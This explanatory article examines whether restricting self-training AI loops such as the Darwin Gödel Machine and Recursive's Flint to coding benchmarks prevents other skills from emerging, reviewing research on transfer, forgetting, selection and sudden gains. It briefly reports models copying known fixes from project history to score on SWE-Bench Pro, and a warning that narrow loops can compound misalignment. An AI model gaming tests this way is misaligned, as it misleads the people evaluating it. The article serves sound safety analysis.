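# Does limiting a self-trained model to a few measured domains stop other capabilities from emerging?

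## What does it mean for a model to train itself on a few measured domains?

A self-trained model is an AI model that improves through a loop in which people make few of the choices. The model or another AI system supplies the training data, the training changes or the code changes. Changes that raise test scores are kept, and the rest are discarded. The tests usually cover a few areas in which a computer can mark the answers, especially programming. These areas are the model's measured domains, also called its evaluation envelope.

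One safety argument holds that training a model on only a few measured domains limits what else it learns. If a self-training loop measures and rewards only coding, the model should get better at coding and little else, and abilities with more dangerous uses should not emerge. The paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, lists the agent's confinement to coding benchmarks among its safety measures. Flint, a free coding model small enough to run on a laptop, is a more recent test case, released by the startup Recursive Superintelligence in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, the company credits its own automated research system with helping to build nearly every part of the model.

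### From base model to coding model

Developers build a large language model in stages, starting with pretraining. A program feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and code and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment of text, or token. The resulting base model has learned whatever helped with prediction, including some chemistry and law as well as Python. Much of this doesn't show under ordinary prompting. Researchers call a skill that is hidden in the weights a latent capability. Elicitation is the work of bringing such skills out with better prompts, tools or tuning.

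Further training then shapes the base model for use. The most relevant kind here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model produces several answers to a problem, a program checks each one against a known solution or a unit test, and an update to the weights makes the correct answers more likely. Nobody has to grade answers by hand, so training can run for as long as the computing budget lasts. However, RLVR needs a program that can check the answers, and many worthwhile tasks have none.

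A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, for instance, an AI agent (a model connected to tools so that it can act in steps) has to reproduce bug fixes and new features from real software projects. The agent gets credit for a task only if its patch passes the tests that failed on the original code and breaks none of the tests that passed before. The score is the share of tasks that earn credit, so it is reliable only if the tests are. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions called for a single space while the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

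### One round of the loop

A round of self-training has four steps: propose a task or a change, carry it out by training or editing, score the result, and keep or discard it. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the company's system in similar terms, adding that it runs many such threads over long periods and uses each result to choose the next experiment. The system's first three test problems each produced a number that a machine could read: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level programs (kernels) that run on graphics chips.

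The compression of Flint is an example of one round. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* says that the Eureka Machine, as the company now calls its system, searched for ways to shrink the finished model. One proposal was to store the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next token, at 4 bits per weight, something engineers normally avoid. The system made the change, then used some extra training to repair the damage. The compressed model trained on its own earlier answers to a small set of prompts the system had selected, with the 16-bit version as its teacher. The final compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit version across Recursive's benchmarks, and the recipe was kept.

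That figure of 0.7 points describes only the benchmarks. It wouldn't show whether the compression had ruined Flint's Portuguese, or had made its coding slightly worse and left its chemistry unchanged. The rule for keeping a change uses only the measured scores, so a change in Flint's Portuguese would not have affected the decision.

Self-training loops measure so few things because they need immediate feedback on whether a change worked, and only some fields provide it. Caution seems to have little to do with it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to verify. The same team gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars in credits and computing, and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both results, and according to the logs, the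 agents dropped promising directions early because of poor or synthetic data. Loops therefore concentrate on coding largely because it has automatic graders. If better graders are developed for other fields, the measured domains will probably widen, and a safety argument that relies on their narrowness will weaken as they do.

### Four kinds of loop

Self-training loops differ in what they change, and the word "self" covers some quite different arrangements.

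In Absolute Zero, a 2025 research system, a single model invents small programming puzzles and then solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results. This training changes the model's own weights, and no person writes the puzzles.

An agent can also post-train a different model. PostTrainBench, a research benchmark, gives an agent a base model, one graphics processor and ten hours to raise that model's score on a given test. The agent chooses the data and the training method, and its own weights don't change.

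The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves its language model's weights unchanged. It edits the code around the model, including the prompts, tools and routines that turn the model into an agent, and tests each new variant on coding tasks. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described a similar process in March 2026. It said its model M2.7 spent more than a hundred rounds reviewing failed runs, editing the code around a coding agent, testing each edit, and keeping or reverting it. Better surrounding code can't add new facts to the weights, but it can draw out more of what is already there, so loops of this kind amount to automated elicitation.

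The Eureka Machine is another kind of system, an automated pipeline that designs a model, from its architecture to the code that runs it. It is connected to the Darwin Gödel Machine through the startup Recursive. Four Recursive employees co-authored the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the startup's investors.

None of this is yet AI that improves itself unaided. According to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, regards one AI improving another as plain improvement, and says recursive self-improvement begins only when ideas, implementation and validation are all automated. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy institute RAND, finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its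 own successors. The paper was written just before Flint came out. Flint might be a partial exception on design, though people still chose what to build and which scores to aim for.

People also seem to have a good deal left to do at OpenAI, a much larger laboratory. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

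### What Recursive claims for Flint

Flint is a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters. It uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token, so it can run at a reasonable speed on a laptop. Recursive says that a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, and that the Eureka Machine contributed to the data, the training recipes, the infrastructure and the software that runs the finished model.

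The company gives three examples. In the first, the system started from an architecture with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and tried other configurations until it had the one with the best projected mix of speed and coding performance. The other two are the compression described above and a set of custom kernels for Apple and Nvidia chips. Constantin reports that, according to Nvidia, the kernels made Flint 55% faster on Nvidia's RTX Spark machines. This gives the claim some outside support, although the news site Infobae reports that Nvidia is also an investor in Recursive.

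All three examples are mainly about making the model small and fast. The company says its system also helped with the data and the training recipes, which do far more to determine what a model knows, but it gives no comparable detail. Those details would help show whether the loop could have produced unplanned abilities.

Recursive's announcement reports an average over six benchmarks. Four of them test coding: Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Bench Pro v2, SWE-Bench Verified and LiveCodeBench v6. The only two outside coding, IFBench and IFEval, test whether a model follows instructions. Scale AI's *Instruction Following* explains that IFEval uses only instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit on the number of words. None of the six tests measures knowledge of weapons, skill at breaking into computers, persuasion or deception.

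Infobae takes three scores from Flint's model card, the data sheet that accompanies the download: 89.7% on SWE-Bench Pro v2, 74.2% on SWE-Bench Verified and 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are again coding tests, and the scores are the company's own. Digital Magazin's *Recursive Flint in Ollama braucht mehr als 16 GB RAM* (2026) notes that neither Nvidia nor Ollama, a program for downloading the model, cites an independent measurement. It is also a little strange that Flint scores higher on SWE-Bench Pro v2 than on SWE-Bench Verified, because Scale AI built the original SWE-Bench Pro to be much harder than Verified. The two editions of Pro may differ a lot, but the mismatch is a reason not to read much into any one of these percentages.

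The set of measured domains has already widened. Recursive retrained its model as Flint 1.1 so that coding agents would issue their commands in the right format. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of tasks completed rose from 67% to 93.5%, according to the company's figures in IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud*. Recursive also reports 66.8% on MCP-Atlas, which isn't strictly a coding test. Scale AI's *MCP Atlas* describes 1,000 tasks across 36 services in five groups: coding, web search and maps, databases, office work such as email and documents, and financial data. Recursive may have trained on tasks like these directly, so the score doesn't show that practice at coding improved office work, but it does show how quickly the work expected of a "coding model" can grow to include tasks like email.

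### Four things that "restricted to coding" can mean

People who call a system restricted to coding may have any of four restrictions in mind, and each can hold without the others.

**Training scope** is the set of tasks and data that change the model's weights or code. A developer could run RLVR on programming puzzles alone and still test every version on medicine and law, publish all the results and give the model access to a bank account. Absolute Zero is a mild real example, since it practised only on coding tasks but its creators also tested it on mathematics. Even then, only the training after the base model was narrow, because the base model had already been pretrained on far more than code. Flint's makers started from scratch, so in principle they could have kept the pretraining narrow too, but a model that follows written English instructions has learned from a fair amount of ordinary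 English.

**Selection scope** is the set of scores used to choose which version of a model to keep. It was narrow in Flint's architecture search, which used speed and coding performance. A narrow selection scope doesn't determine what text the model trains on. A developer can train on much of the internet and keep the version with the best coding score, and that version will still have what it learned from text unrelated to coding. Conversely, a team can train on code alone and drop any version that gets worse at conversation.

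A company may also run more tests than it reports. If it publishes six results, an outsider can't tell from them whether it ran six tests or fifty. No one can infer from the lack of a published hacking score for Flint whether Flint can hack, or whether Recursive checked. Narrow reporting is the evidence the public most often has, and it is the weakest evidence that a model's abilities are narrow.

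**Permissions to act** are the files, networks and accounts that a running model can reach. They depend little on the weights. In Recursive's own tests, the same Flint model had internet access during Terminal-Bench but not during the two SWE-Bench tests. A developer can run a broadly skilled model in a sealed environment, or give a narrow one free access to a company's servers. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls these permissions. The French site Menow notes that a model running on someone's own computer can still send data out if the user lets it browse or call an outside service. Flint's licence also lets anyone modify the model, so others can change which domains it is trained on.

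Statements about one of these restrictions are easily mistaken for statements about another. According to Infobae, Socher has said that Flint comes from a system that cannot escape human control. That is a claim about permissions and supervision. Even if it is true, we still wouldn't know what Flint learned during training. The safety argument depends on a different claim, about how training and selection shape what a model can do, and the label "coding model" doesn't establish it.

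### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities also differ from its propensities. A capability is something a model can do when someone prompts, equips or tunes it well, while a propensity is something it tends to do without being pushed. One model may be able to write a working computer virus but never do so unasked, and another may keep trying to cheat on tests but lack the skill to succeed.

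Results on SWE-Bench Pro show the difference between a capability and a propensity. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis found some models had copied the correct fix from a project's history instead of working it out. Being able to search a project's history is a useful capability, while tending to do so when the task is to solve the problem is a propensity. A copied fix gets the same score as one the model worked out, so a loop that selects on the score alone will favour copying wherever it works. Recursive seems to have had this in mind for Terminal-Bench, where it counted solutions that Flint had looked up as failures.

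Both matter to the safety argument, and one can change without the other. Self-training confined to coding might add no dangerous skill but make the model more likely to use one it learned in pretraining. It might also sharpen a skill with uses far outside coding while the model's everyday behavior stays as mild as before. A test for only one of these changes can miss the other.

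## Why would a skill that nothing rewards stay weak, and how can it grow anyway?

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) count their system's narrow scope as a safety measure, but they also see a problem with it. The system could work only on raising its scores on particular coding benchmarks by editing its own Python code, which limited the changes it might make. The researchers also ran their agents in sealed environments with strict time limits and kept a record of every change for people to review.

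The same discussion includes a warning that if the benchmarks miss properties that matter, such as safety and robustness, the loop could make an agent's misalignment (its departure from what people intend) worse with each generation. Both statements can be true. A narrow benchmark limits what the loop selects for, but it doesn't filter out side effects that leave the score unchanged, just as it wouldn't have filtered out damage to Flint's Portuguese.

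The system also faced a real restriction on what it could edit, since it couldn't alter the weights of its language model. Limiting it to Python was less restrictive than it sounds, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, Python can express any program a computer can run. They found no sign of harmful behaviour. They attributed the safety of the work partly to measures like sandboxing and partly to the limitations of the models then available, and those limitations won't last.

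*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, offers a more general hope for narrow systems. It describes a space with one dimension for each capability. Some combinations of capabilities are strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and some weaker ones might still deliver much of the benefit people expect from superintelligence. The post proposes building systems of the second kind, in what it calls the Goldilocks Zone. They would have "spiked" profiles, very strong in some skills and weak in others. For example, a drug-discovery assistant might be excellent at designing experiments but poor at persuading people or copying itself to another computer.

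As evidence, Mateusz cites AlphaFold, a powerful biology system that has no prospect of causing an existential catastrophe on its own. Mateusz also cites the uneven skills of chatbots in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe properly. The chatbot evidence is now old, and Mateusz didn't claim to know how long such gaps would last. AlphaFold is better evidence that a narrow system can be useful, but it is very different from a language model trained on much of the internet.

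Even this proposal doesn't endorse a self-trained coding model. In its example of a software-writing agent, Mateusz forbids the agent to improve itself and says it should lack the ability to do so or to plant security holes. Mateusz also warns of "high-risk" domains, where the skills that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage, and gives software for life-critical systems as one example.

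### The argument in five premises

The best version of the argument for restriction goes like this:

1. The loop changes the model only by training on the measured domains or by selecting versions according to their scores there.
2. Such changes strengthen a skill only if using the skill raises those scores.
3. The dangerous skills don't raise those scores.
4. A skill that nothing strengthens stays at its old level or fades.
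5. The dangerous skills were weak when the loop began.

If all five premises are true, the dangerous skills will still be weak when the loop ends. Engineers can check the first by reading the code that runs the loop, and a fair amount of research supports the fourth. The other three are more doubtful, because a skill might grow as a by-product without being rewarded, a dangerous skill might be useful for coding, or a dangerous skill might have been strong from the start without anyone noticing.

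A skill can grow even if it is unobserved, meaning that nobody looks at how well the model performs it. Only a lack of reinforcement could keep it weak, and a skill is unreinforced if none of the changes that the loop makes or keeps strengthens it. So a loop that measures only coding may still be developing other skills.

Suppose a developer runs the same self-training loop twice, with the same data and random numbers. During the second run, another computer tests every version on hacking tasks and saves the results in a file that nobody opens. The two final models will be identical, because the extra tests didn't affect the weights. Dropping such tests therefore can't make a model any safer, and it leaves no results to check later.

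A training loop can also reinforce a skill that nobody observes, such as looking up finished fixes in a project's history. So the absence of a hacking benchmark neither supports nor undermines premises 2 and 3, which need their own evidence.

### What favours the argument

People usually defend the fourth premise by pointing to forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training on one task can damage its performance on another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. Enough training on coding might weaken a model's chemistry skills, which would make it less able to help someone develop chemical weapons.

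*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in almost 30 combinations of model and training. It compared answers before and after training question by question, because an average can stay the same while a model forgets some facts and learns others. It also corrected for lucky guesses. General models given further pretraining on code or mathematics lost a small to moderate amount across most kinds of knowledge and rarely improved outside their specialty, which is quite close to what the restriction argument predicts.

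However, larger models forgot less, and some of the loss may have been only apparent. A coding model asked who had been president of the United States might answer and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Harmon and colleagues caution that when a model gets a question wrong that it used to get right, the knowledge may still be there but harder to bring out. A dangerous skill that has faded in this way could come back with a better prompt.

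The training method also seems to matter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers from elsewhere, and separately reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, as measured on unrelated benchmarks.

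The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which measures how far the model's output probabilities had moved. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a model half that size. Training on one task lowered scores on the others by an average of 5.1 points with supervised fine-tuning and raised them by 2.3 with reinforcement learning.

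Coding loops that change weights often use reinforcement learning, which seems to cause the least forgetting. This is a problem for the restriction argument, though the difference in forgetting may be smaller in practice. Harmon and colleagues found that the two methods behaved similarly in the publicly released models they examined.

Forgetting can also remove things developers want to keep. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 80 billion parameters and found that further training affected robustness and default behaviour as well as factual knowledge. A model that has forgotten some chemistry may be a little safer, but not if it has also lost good behaviour it learned in earlier training.

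An unrewarded skill can also stay weak because a small network has limited capacity, which frequent tasks tend to fill. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple theory of this. Each feature a network could learn has a utility, which is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task. Under this theory, a network with room for a hundred features ends up with the hundred that have the highest utility.

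They then observed this in small artificial networks by withholding a rare task and reintroducing it at intervals. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time, then lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Wider networks retained what they had learned and built on it, because they already knew the common tasks well enough that training on them no longer caused large changes. The team found the same pattern in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, where only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

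In this theory, a task that never appears in training has a utility of zero, so no network will learn it, however large. This supports restriction. But Huang and colleagues designed their artificial tasks to share no features, so the theory leaves out overlap between skills, which is what critics of restriction worry about. The capacity argument also weakens as models grow, since a larger model has less need to drop one skill to make room for another.

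The most convincing reason to expect an unrewarded skill to stay weak is that some skills need facts or practice that the training loop never supplies. A model won't learn the conditions for an unfamiliar chemical reaction by practicing unit tests if neither its pretraining data nor the loop's data contains them.

A skill can also fail to develop, even when it is rewarded directly, if the model never practises the simpler skills it builds on. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to determine whether a set of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Four simple tasks used four bits each, and a harder task combined all sixteen. When training included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the harder one, compared with none of the 40 trained on the harder task alone.

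The same result is a problem for anyone who wants a model to be both narrow and strong. If excellent coding depends on simpler skills from many fields, a developer may have to train the model on those fields too. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars work without training on a broad body of text.

### Shared weights

An unrewarded skill can still grow in at least four ways. The worked examples use invented numbers to show how each one works, and they are not estimates for a real system.

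Training follows a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on a task, or loss, would change if each weight moved slightly. The training program moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. If the model uses some of the same weights for another task, its loss on that task will change too. For a small step on task A, the effect on task B is roughly:

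change in B's loss ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two tasks. The dot product in the brackets is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

If the step size is 0.1, the gradients for A and B have lengths 2 and 1, and the cosine between them is 0.3, a training step on A lowers A's loss by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. It also lowers B's loss by 0.1 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.06, so B improves without any training on it. With a cosine of −0.3, B's loss would rise by 0.06 instead, which researchers call negative transfer.

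The formula assumes plain gradient descent and a step small enough that the gradients barely change during it. Multiplying 0.06 by a thousand steps would be wrong because the angle between the gradients can change during training. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) gives an artificial example in which the gradients of two tasks have a cosine of 1 at one setting of the weights and −1 at another. The paper proposes training on a helper task only while the cosine isn't negative. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a similar rule for models that learn tasks one after another.

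A cosine of 0.3 is probably also too high. In the image-recognition tasks of *ForkMerge* (2023), the gradients of different tasks were usually nearly perpendicular, and strong agreement or conflict was rare. Zhu and colleagues compared the weight changes produced by reinforcement learning on different tasks and found an average cosine of around 0.00001.

Yet scores on untrained tasks rose in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. One possible explanation is that the formula compares A's training step with B's gradient, while they compared the total changes from separate training runs. A model may be able to improve at science questions in many ways, and practice at mathematics could improve it in a way that practice at science doesn't. Nearly perpendicular changes are therefore weaker evidence that the skills are separate than they appear.

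Training on one task doesn't guarantee gains on another that uses the same parts of the network, either. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined 24 pairs of tasks in three fairly small language models. The more components two tasks shared, the more performance on one tended to fall after fine-tuning on the other. Overlap seems to make side effects more likely without determining whether they help or hurt.

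Overlap is also hard to predict from task descriptions. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of bit-counting tasks that used entirely different bits, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one family. They could often still recover some performance on the other. The amount of overlap varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

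### Selection

A loop can also strengthen a skill by choosing between versions of a model, even if it never trains on anything related to that skill. Suppose it produces 20 versions and keeps the one with the best coding score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If skill at finding security flaws, which nobody tested, has a correlation of 0.5 with the coding score among those versions, the version it keeps will on average be about 0.93 standard deviations above the mean at finding flaws.

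This calculation assumes that the two skills are jointly normal, which roughly means that they vary together along a straight line. The correlation also has to hold among the 20 candidates, which are closely related, so a correlation between benchmarks across unrelated models may be a poor guide. The gain can also be tiny in absolute terms. If the versions all find between 10 and 11 flaws out of 100, then 0.93 standard deviations is less than one flaw. Even in coding, the real gain is smaller than the measured one, since the version with the best score probably had some luck on the test.

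If another skill had no correlation with the measured one, selection would leave it unchanged on average, and if the correlation were negative, selection would make it worse. So the restriction argument can still hold under selection, but only where a dangerous skill has little to do with the measured one. That seems more plausible for skill at growing bacteria than for skill at finding flaws in software.

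The Darwin Gödel Machine selects less strictly than the best-of-20 example. Zhang and colleagues made an agent's chance of becoming a parent roughly proportional to its score, and reduced it for agents that already had many offspring. They kept every agent that could still edit code in the archive, with some chance of selection, so that an unpromising version could lead to a better one later. The best agent on SWE-bench did descend from versions whose scores had dipped. Selecting this way weakens the pressure towards any one skill, but it also lets traits with no immediate benefit survive for many rounds.

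### Shared steps

A long task usually consists of smaller steps, many of which are also part of other kinds of work. An agent that breaks into a computer has to read unfamiliar code, run commands, interpret error messages and keep track of what it has tried. An agent that fixes bugs has to do the same things.

Small gains on each step can produce a large gain on a long task. If an agent completes each step correctly 80% of the time, it will complete ten in a row about 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). If training on ordinary bugs raises the reliability of each step to 95%, success on the ten-step task rises by 49 percentage points, to 60%.

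The example assumes that every step is equally hard, that failures are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. Real agents can often notice an error and try again, which would raise both success rates and change the gap between them. More importantly, the example assumes that coding practice improves all ten steps. Suppose it improves nine of them, but the tenth needs a fact the model doesn't have, which it guesses correctly 5% of the time. Success on the whole task then rises only from 0.7% to about 3%. The point about missing facts is strongest in cases like this, where one step that the loop can't improve may hold back an otherwise capable agent. But the protection disappears if the agent can look the fact up or a person supplies it.

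*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of how practice at short tasks prepares a model for long ones when reinforcement learning mixes the two. If the longer tasks are much harder, the model gets almost no reward on them for a long time and then improves rapidly. During that time, training on the shorter tasks keeps improving internal features that the longer ones need, even after the model has nearly mastered the shorter ones. A test on the longer tasks would show hardly any progress during this preparation.

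This suggests that a score near zero can be a poor measure of how much more training a skill needs. It doesn't show that a model would learn a long task that was missing from training, because the theory assumes that the training mixture includes the longer tasks and that training rewards success on them.

### Skills that were already there

The fifth premise is that the dangerous skills were weak when the loop began. A developer who believes this has usually seen the model do poorly on an ordinary test, but a poor result could also mean that the test failed to bring the skill out.

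The language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine was capable of much more than the original agent could get out of it. With the model frozen, the system's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to pick the best one.

Repeated attempts alone can substantially raise a model's success rate. A model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in three attempts about 49% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Benefiting from this also requires a reliable way to pick out the correct answer, which is easier for code with good tests than for most other work.

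These improvements are not limited to harmless code, so an agent that can edit files precisely and choose between several attempts may also be better at writing malicious software, if the underlying model knows how. It will be no better at a subject the model never learned, unless its new tools let it look things up.

Training that does change the weights can have a similar effect. Harmon and colleagues found that some models got much better at mathematics after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow ordinary requests. They think the gains probably came from bringing out what the models already knew. For a safety case, it makes little difference whether a loop created a skill or merely made it usable, because either way the released model can do something that the earlier tests didn't show.

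### Sudden and random gains

The argument for restriction would be easier to check if skills grew gradually, because developers could watch for early signs. But some skills seem to appear suddenly, and researchers have argued for years about whether these jumps are real. Sceptics say the jumps only appear because of all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model zero whether it gets nine digits of a ten-digit answer right or none.

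Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which set a model's initial weights and other chance details. They tested the models on sums longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The probability of success rose fairly smoothly with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could still have seen a sudden jump.

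The two groups remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the mirage explanation can't account for everything. The team also found two groups among 80 retrained copies of a half-billion-parameter language model, this time on multiple-choice questions. When those questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies learned to give valid answers and others scored near zero. When they made up more than 20%, every copy scored at about the level of guessing or higher.

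In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the same kind of randomness during training. They used saved copies of Pythia, a family of research models, with ten random seeds at each size. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. This ability appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, and some of the smallest models never acquired it.

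The jump coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. When the team copied a few attention patterns from just after the jump into the version from just before it, they recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier version already had nearly everything it needed even though it failed the test. The models had fewer than a billion parameters and did elementary tasks, and nobody knows yet whether more sophisticated skills in larger models develop the same way.

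In both studies, the skills had some basis in earlier training. The models had practised shorter sums or multiple-choice questions, or had read a large amount of general text. But the studies suggest that even if tests find no sign of a skill in one version of a model, it may appear in the next without any change in the training data.

Suppose a loop trains 20 versions of a model independently and keeps one based on its coding score. If each version has a 5% chance of developing some unwanted skill, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have it. If the skill is unrelated to the coding score, the version the loop keeps still has only a 5% chance of having it. If the skill helps with coding, that chance is higher, because the loop tends to pick versions that have the skill.

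## Do gains from training on one domain carry over to others?

Researchers can check whether skills carry over by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. In the experiments described here, people chose the training data, so there is little doubt about what each model was trained on. Most of the experiments used reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, as many self-training loops do. Models usually improve less outside their training domain than inside it, but some improve a lot outside it and others get much worse there.

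### From coding to law and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 openly released RL-trained models with the models they started from. The 18 models had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and their developers had disclosed which problems they used for RL. All the models were tested on the same 16 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes questions on law, medicine and finance. On average, the RL-trained models scored 2.9 percentage points higher than their starting models in the domains used for their RL training and 3.2 points lower in the others.

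Those averages combine very different outcomes. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training domains, while the other six improved by a statistically significant amount. Two sizes of the Absolute Zero model were near opposite ends of the range, as one lost 23 points and the other gained 24.

Eight of the models also got worse at what they were trained on, so their losses elsewhere are weak evidence about transfer. Some of the changes in score may have had nothing to do with reasoning. On PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers to each question, one finance model scored 1.3% and its starting model 3.3%, although guessing would score about 33%. Both models probably gave answers in a form that the marking program couldn't read.

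The 18 models also differed in training method and data, so Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained three copies of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in either mathematics, coding or knowledge-intensive reasoning. Outside its own domain, no copy improved significantly overall, and the mathematics and coding copies got significantly worse. The coding copy got worse at the knowledge questions, as the argument for restriction predicts, but the mathematics copy got better at coding. Oddly, the knowledge copy got better at mathematics and worse at the kind of question it had practised.

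Changing the starting model reversed the overall result for mathematics. After the same kind of training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model made a small but significant gain of 1.4 points outside mathematics, whereas the original model had lost 1.8 points.

### The Guru experiment

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found much more transfer. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a piece of code does without running it) and tables (answering questions about tabular data).

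The team trained six copies of the 7-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5, each on 3,000 problems from a different domain, and tested every copy on 13 tasks across all six domains. The table shows the change from the base model's score in percentage points, with the domain each copy was trained on in bold.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
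| Mathematics | **+17.0** | +2.6 | +5.2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +2.7 |
| Coding | +5.9 | **+9.3** | +7.2 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| Science | +16.5 | +1.3 | **+3.7** | +2.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Logic | +5.8 | +6.8 | +5.2 | **+25.4** | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| Simulation | +13.4 | +5.8 | +7.7 | +4.4 | **+8.0** | +8.7 |
| Tables | +11.5 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +2.8 | +2.5 | **+23.2** |

No copy's average score fell in any domain. Training on science raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, and training on coding raised the science score more than training on science did. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a very similar pattern.

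Logic was much harder to improve by training on other domains. One logic test uses zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. The base model scored 4.1%. Training on logic raised the score to 42.2%, but training on mathematics, coding, science or tables left it at 4.1%. The fourth premise of the restriction argument therefore held almost perfectly for this skill.

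The table probably overstates accidental transfer. For each training run, the team kept the saved version with the best average score across all 13 tasks. The training scope was narrow but the selection scope was broad, so a version that improved at mathematics but got worse at law-like or puzzle-like tasks was less likely to be kept. A loop that selected on coding alone wouldn't filter out losses or favor gains in other domains. The tests were also small, with at most 200 questions each. At a score of 30% on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so gains of one or two points could easily be noise.

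### Learning from the model's own answers

The training method also affects how far a skill spreads. On-policy training uses answers the model being trained has just produced, while off-policy training uses answers from elsewhere, such as a person or another model. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a model learning from its own attempts can correct its own mistakes directly, but in RL it gets very little information from each attempt. It may learn that an answer of 21 was wrong without learning whether it misread the problem or made an arithmetic mistake.

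*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities*, a paper presented in 2026, examined more than 20 open models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and instruction following. Most of the models that excelled at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. To test how the training method affects transfer, the researchers then trained models on mathematics alone, using either RL or supervised tuning. The RL-trained models did better on other tasks, and the supervised ones often lost general ability.

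The paper attributes the difference to on-policy training rather than to RL itself. Models that learned from their own answers transferred better, whether they were trained with RL or supervision. In early runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, supervised tuning on other models' answers also changed the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks far more than RL did. On an instruction-following test, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.283 after supervised tuning and 0.019 after RL.

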